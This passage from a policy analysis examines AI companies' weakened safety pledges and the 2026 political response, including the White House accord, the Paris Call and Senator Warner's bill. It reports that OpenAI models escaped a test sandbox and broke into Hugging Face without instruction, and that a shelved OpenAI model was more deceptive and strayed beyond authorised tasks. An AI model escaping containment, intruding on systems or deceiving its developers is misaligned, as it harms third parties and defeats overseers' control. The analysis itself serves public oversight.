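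The most important limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, even though Anthropic's own framework was part of the study. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on which ones a company had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

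The lenient rate is especially uncertain. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67 to 64 per cent. The strict rate also depends on what counts as one change, and falls to 49 per cent if each section of a framework counts once. Readers of a company's own account will probably miss a large share of the changes, but the exact share is uncertain.

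The Californian and European rules on revisions let companies explain their changes in general terms. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment.

Anthropic's April 2026 revision shows why this might help. The company described its changes as mostly clarifications, but Zhu found that four commitments had become weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly explained only three. The redline did not show whether the other two strengthened or weakened the commitments.

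## AI agent incidents and the political response, summer to December 2026

While companies were loosening their safety frameworks, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) began causing trouble outside the companies that built them. In July 2026, one such incident presented Congress with a clear victim, which the broken pledges had mostly not done. If broken trust leads to rigid laws, this incident should have led to some, because it followed three years of missed and weakened promises. Instead, by early December the federal government had obtained another set of voluntary promises.

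### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models for other developers. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI was testing the models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The models got out, reached the internet and used a previously unknown method of attack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and for several days nobody there knew about it.

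OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face incident as the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models. A very capable research model that only OpenAI staff could use was mainly responsible. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security failure, but later concluded that the models had used unintended methods to solve hard tasks.

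OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. It saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the test continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack.

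The incident was more an accident than a broken pledge. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models for hacking abilities, and it was testing these models when they escaped. It had not promised that its tests would never hurt anyone. The incident is therefore better evidence of how governments respond to accidents than of how they respond to broken promises.

The first political fight afterwards was over a possible US ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many AI companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging the government not to impose one. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign. A ban would have been about as prescriptive as AI law can get. Some safety advocates worry about open-weight models because users can sometimes remove their protections, and Perrigo reports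 that they are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed models. But the model that attacked Hugging Face was closed, so a ban would have been an odd response to that incident.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI and called for "radical transparency", including complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power.

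### Companies ask for rules, and OpenAI holds back a model

More incidents came to light over the following weeks. By October, companies' agents had meddled with everything from government websites to healthcare data, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Several chief executives responded by asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their increasingly urgent warnings in mid-September and Washington's lack of interest. Amodei was the most outspoken in calling for developers to slow down.

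The companies' calls for regulation reverse the usual account, in which angry legislators impose rules on a reluctant industry. The calls make sense if AI companies share a reputation, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. A careful company's reputation will still suffer if a rival's agents break into a hospital's systems, and a law would bind the rival too. Companies also risk little by asking for regulation that the president is unlikely to sign, so their calls don't prove that they would have welcomed a demanding law.

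On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

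No law is known to have required OpenAI to withhold the model, but the company did not release it in October, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding the model is a better example of a company keeping to its own safety standards than anything in the first two years of the pledges, when the promises companies kept were mostly to publish documents. It also counts against the view that a company will always abandon a voluntary standard once it becomes expensive.

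But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Its models had carried out the summer's most notorious attack, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its president was due at the White House. A company has more reason to hold back a model when legislators are watching. Short and Toffel found a similar effect among factories that promised to police themselves. OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra had failed and that its successor was good enough to release.

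### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leaders of six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks that each company promised:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
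2. An internal team with the authority to make sure that these controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, to assess whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time" and said they would carry them out either way.

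A law with these contents would be management-based, but the accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for breaking it. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

The four layers look much like Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation without the enforcement. In his model, the head of a company's internal inspectors had to alert a government agency if managers overruled them, while under the accord the internal team reports to the company's board. If executives ignore a security warning, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the attack on Hugging Face, the board may hear about it, but nobody has to tell a public official.

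The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls work as the company intends, and the company decides what the controls should do. If a company planned to check one in every hundred of its agents' actions and did so, the auditor could truthfully report that the system was working as intended, although nobody had checked the other 99. None of the four steps requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

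Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the promises repeat things these companies were already doing or had already promised. The voluntary promise to use an outside auditor is more significant, because California's legislators had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

The industry largely wrote the accord itself. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he proposed it at the dinner, held for Chinese President Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

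### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
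| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. For example, anyone can ask Meta on 1 January who its auditor is. Companies kept most of their earlier promises with deadlines, such as the one in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, though often at the last minute. xAI is the exception worth watching, because it missed its own deadline for a finished framework by more than three months.

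Most of the deadlines are for setting things up, and there is no deadline for an auditor to finish its work. The last promise is also softer than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee first meets in March could still say that it had aimed for January.

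### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The alerts could be useful. If another developer had seen its models escape a sandbox in the spring and told OpenAI, OpenAI might have stopped its own test in May. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company skip outside testing of the model it most wants to sell.

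Neither pledge covers the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, Google and Meta signed only the White House accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary promises reduced support for regulation much more when every company in an industry took part. If the same is true of AI, these pledges will reduce demands for a law less than their signatories may hope.

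### The case for the accord and the case against it

The administration mainly argues that regulation would slow a technology that is driving economic growth and that China is also racing to develop. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" it. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump also argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them. This argument has some merit, since regulators do lack expertise in AI, but it is in tension with the accord, which depends on outside auditors.

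When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

Supporters outside the government have argued for the accord more carefully. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

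Another advantage of the accord is speed. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week and promised to have auditors three months later, a pace Congress has rarely matched. The accord could also become a draft for a law, as the oil industry's voluntary safety system did after Deepwater Horizon. By then, the companies and their auditors would have learned which parts work.

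The main argument against the accord is that a company faces no consequences for breaking it. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Industrial history supports this view. The nuclear industry's own inspectors changed little at Peach Bottom until the federal regulator shut the plant down, and Responsible Care, which had no comparable regulator behind it, did not speed up cuts in pollution.

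Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks voluntary steps can't work while companies are racing each other and the public bears the harm from their mistakes. He wants regulation and strong legal liability. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, warned that incidents like the summer's hacks will have worse consequences as models improve.

Another objection is that the accord may delay a law. The companies already do much of what it requires, so signing makes sense for them even if it makes a law only slightly less likely. House Speaker Mike Johnson did use the accord to put off legislation. After the White House meeting, he praised the companies' "statement of principles" and did not commit Congress to writing any legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). But Johnson had shown little sign of wanting a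 law beforehand, so the accord may have given him an excuse more than it changed his position.

The accord is probably better than nothing, because a company with an auditor and a board committee is a little less likely to ignore the kind of warning that OpenAI ignored. It would be worse than nothing if it held back a law, but there is little sign that one would have passed without the accord.

### Senator Warner's bill

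While the executives were at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Roll Call describes what it would require. Developers of frontier models would have to:

- adopt safety plans
- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release
- tell the government about safety and security incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours when national security is in immediate danger.

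The board would also set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

Most of this is fairly flexible. The safety plans are management-based, and the incident reports are a disclosure rule. The 30-day deadline is looser than California's 15 days. The 45-day period is fixed, but it doesn't restrict how companies build models, and a company could use the time to finish its own tests. Only the standards could become prescriptive, depending on what the board wrote. It might require companies to run dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection, or it might require only that no model can escape and let companies choose the method.

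The board's standards would also matter most for preventing another Hugging Face incident. Early access would not have helped, because the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI was not about to release. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover that model either. Rules that take effect when a company releases a model can come too late, because an agent can now do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. The White House accord handles this problem better than a release rule, since its controls apply during training.

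Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal law must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily.

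Cruz had a point about haste, because Warner's bill did not yet have a number. This was the nearest Congress came to the rushed law that the claim predicts. But Warner said he had cut the bill down as far as possible, and what remained was mostly planning and reporting. Legislators in a hurry may find it easier to write a vague law than a rigid one, since detail takes time.

The deeper disagreement was over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Cruz has long wanted it to, and the Cato Institute does too. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post about Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the state rules. Safety groups want states to remain free to set stricter rules. Both sides can therefore support a federal law in principle and still block each other's version,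 and their dispute has little to do with whether the rules are prescriptive.

### Other binding proposals

Some Republicans want binding rules too. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for compulsory pre-release testing on national security grounds in an article published on the day of the accord. He also planned a bill on AI companies' liability. Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

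Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a kill switch bill. Requiring a way to shut down an AI system is more prescriptive than asking for a safety plan, because legislators choose the safeguard in advance. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar requirement. A kill switch is sensible, and requiring one seems unlikely to make people less safe unless companies relied on it too much. But it works only if somebody knows that something is wrong, so OpenAI's employees would not have used one during the days when they didn't know what their models were doing.

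Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the attack broke California's law against computer hacking. According to Duball, they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by saying its models acted on their own.

Liability works somewhat like a performance-based rule, since a company can choose its own precautions but pays if they fail, and it needs no new agency. But a company that can't predict what a court will punish may take too few precautions or spend money on the wrong ones. Anthropic warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that it was unclear which laws might apply. Damages also come after the harm, so they are of little use if the harm is a catastrophe.

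Some states moved to pause permits for new data centres, which was the bluntest measure of the period. A pause is highly prescriptive, because a company can't avoid it by being careful. It is also the strict rule here most likely to backfire. Trump warned that opposition might force data centres to "go overseas or other locations", and if they moved somewhere with weaker oversight, the pause could add to the danger from AI. But the opposition is mostly local, and the remedies Trump announced were money for schools and steps to lower energy costs. People who object to a data centre because of their electricity bills are not reacting to a broken safety pledge.

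| Measure | Kind of rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with a management-based design | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December |
| Paris Call | Voluntary testing and sharing of information | Signed |
| Warner's bill | Management-based and disclosure rules, plus standards for a board to write | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
| Hawley's testing plan | Compulsory testing before release | Proposed |
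| Kennedy's bill | Prescriptive about one safeguard | Proposed |
| Class action against OpenAI | Liability under existing law | Filed |

### Do critics cite broken pledges or incidents?

The coalition letter that ARI and nineteen other organisations sent to the Senate on 16 September is about trust, so any influence of broken pledges would be likely to show there. Its signatories begin with the summer's incidents and with whistleblowers' accounts, which they say "demand a strong response". They accuse AI companies of breaking the public's trust by "releasing products that endanger users" rather than by breaking pledges. They mention the companies' commitments mainly to complain that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are keeping them, and they even describe recent voluntary promises of transparency as a step forward.

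The letter cites both the incidents and the pledges, but its argument is based mostly on the incidents. Its complaint about the pledges is that outsiders can't verify them, which would be a good reason for a law even if every company had kept its word.

Warner's allies argued similarly. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to the incidents companies had disclosed and gave some of the companies credit for responding. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of profit. His distrust came from the companies' incentives and would apply even to a company that had never made a promise. Schatz also told reporters that senators should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, so he evidently did not think the existing record of broken promises was enough reason to return.

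The clearest example of critics using a withdrawn pledge against a company was a statement on 18 November organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

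This is good evidence that people who follow the subject can lose trust in a company that withdraws a promise, but weaker evidence that the loss of trust leads to rigid law. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and generally dislike regulation. They agreed about Anthropic but would probably disagree about almost any bill. The statement also singled out a company whose chief executive had been asking for stricter law, so it could make one of the industry's main advocates of regulation less persuasive.

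### What the public wanted

Americans wanted AI regulation before most of the breaches happened. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent were more worried that it would go too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

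In October 2026, after the incidents, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. The three questions differ too much to show whether opinion hardened. They cover how much regulation people want or how fast AI should develop, but not what kind of law people want. Someone who answered "not far enough" might be satisfied with a disclosure rule or might want a ban.

They also do not mention broken pledges. To test the second step of the claim, a pollster would have to ask the same people about their trust in a company before and after they learned that it had broken a promise. Kolcava's Swiss experiment came close to this for environmental promises and found that trust fell while demand for laws barely changed.

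### The election and the next Congress

AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Voters can see these things in their own lives, unlike a missed deadline in a safety framework.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those favouring AI safety did well. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely.

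So far, the federal response fits poorly with the claim that broken pledges lead to rigid regulation. The public knew about several broken promises, OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and some of the industry's own leaders were asking for rules. Yet the White House accepted another pledge, and one senator stopped the bill that reached the floor. KQED, carrying an Associated Press report, says the country is now further from governing AI than it was a few years ago. That is too pessimistic if it includes the states, since California now has a binding law and New York's takes effect in January. It is fair for the federal government, because the Biden administration had at least presented its pledges as a first step towards binding rules.

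Much of this may reflect who was in power. Trump had opposed AI regulation long before the accord, and a president who wanted a law might have used the same incidents to get one. The period is also short. Congress took about nine months to pass a drug law after the elixir deaths of 1937. The Hugging Face incident caused no known deaths, and only about five months had passed since it became public.

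The new Congress meets in January 2027, a few weeks before the accord's last deadlines. If a company misses them, Democrats will be able to hold hearings, which they could not do in the minority. That would be the most direct test so far of whether a broken AI pledge can lead to a federal law. To pass one, Democrats would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
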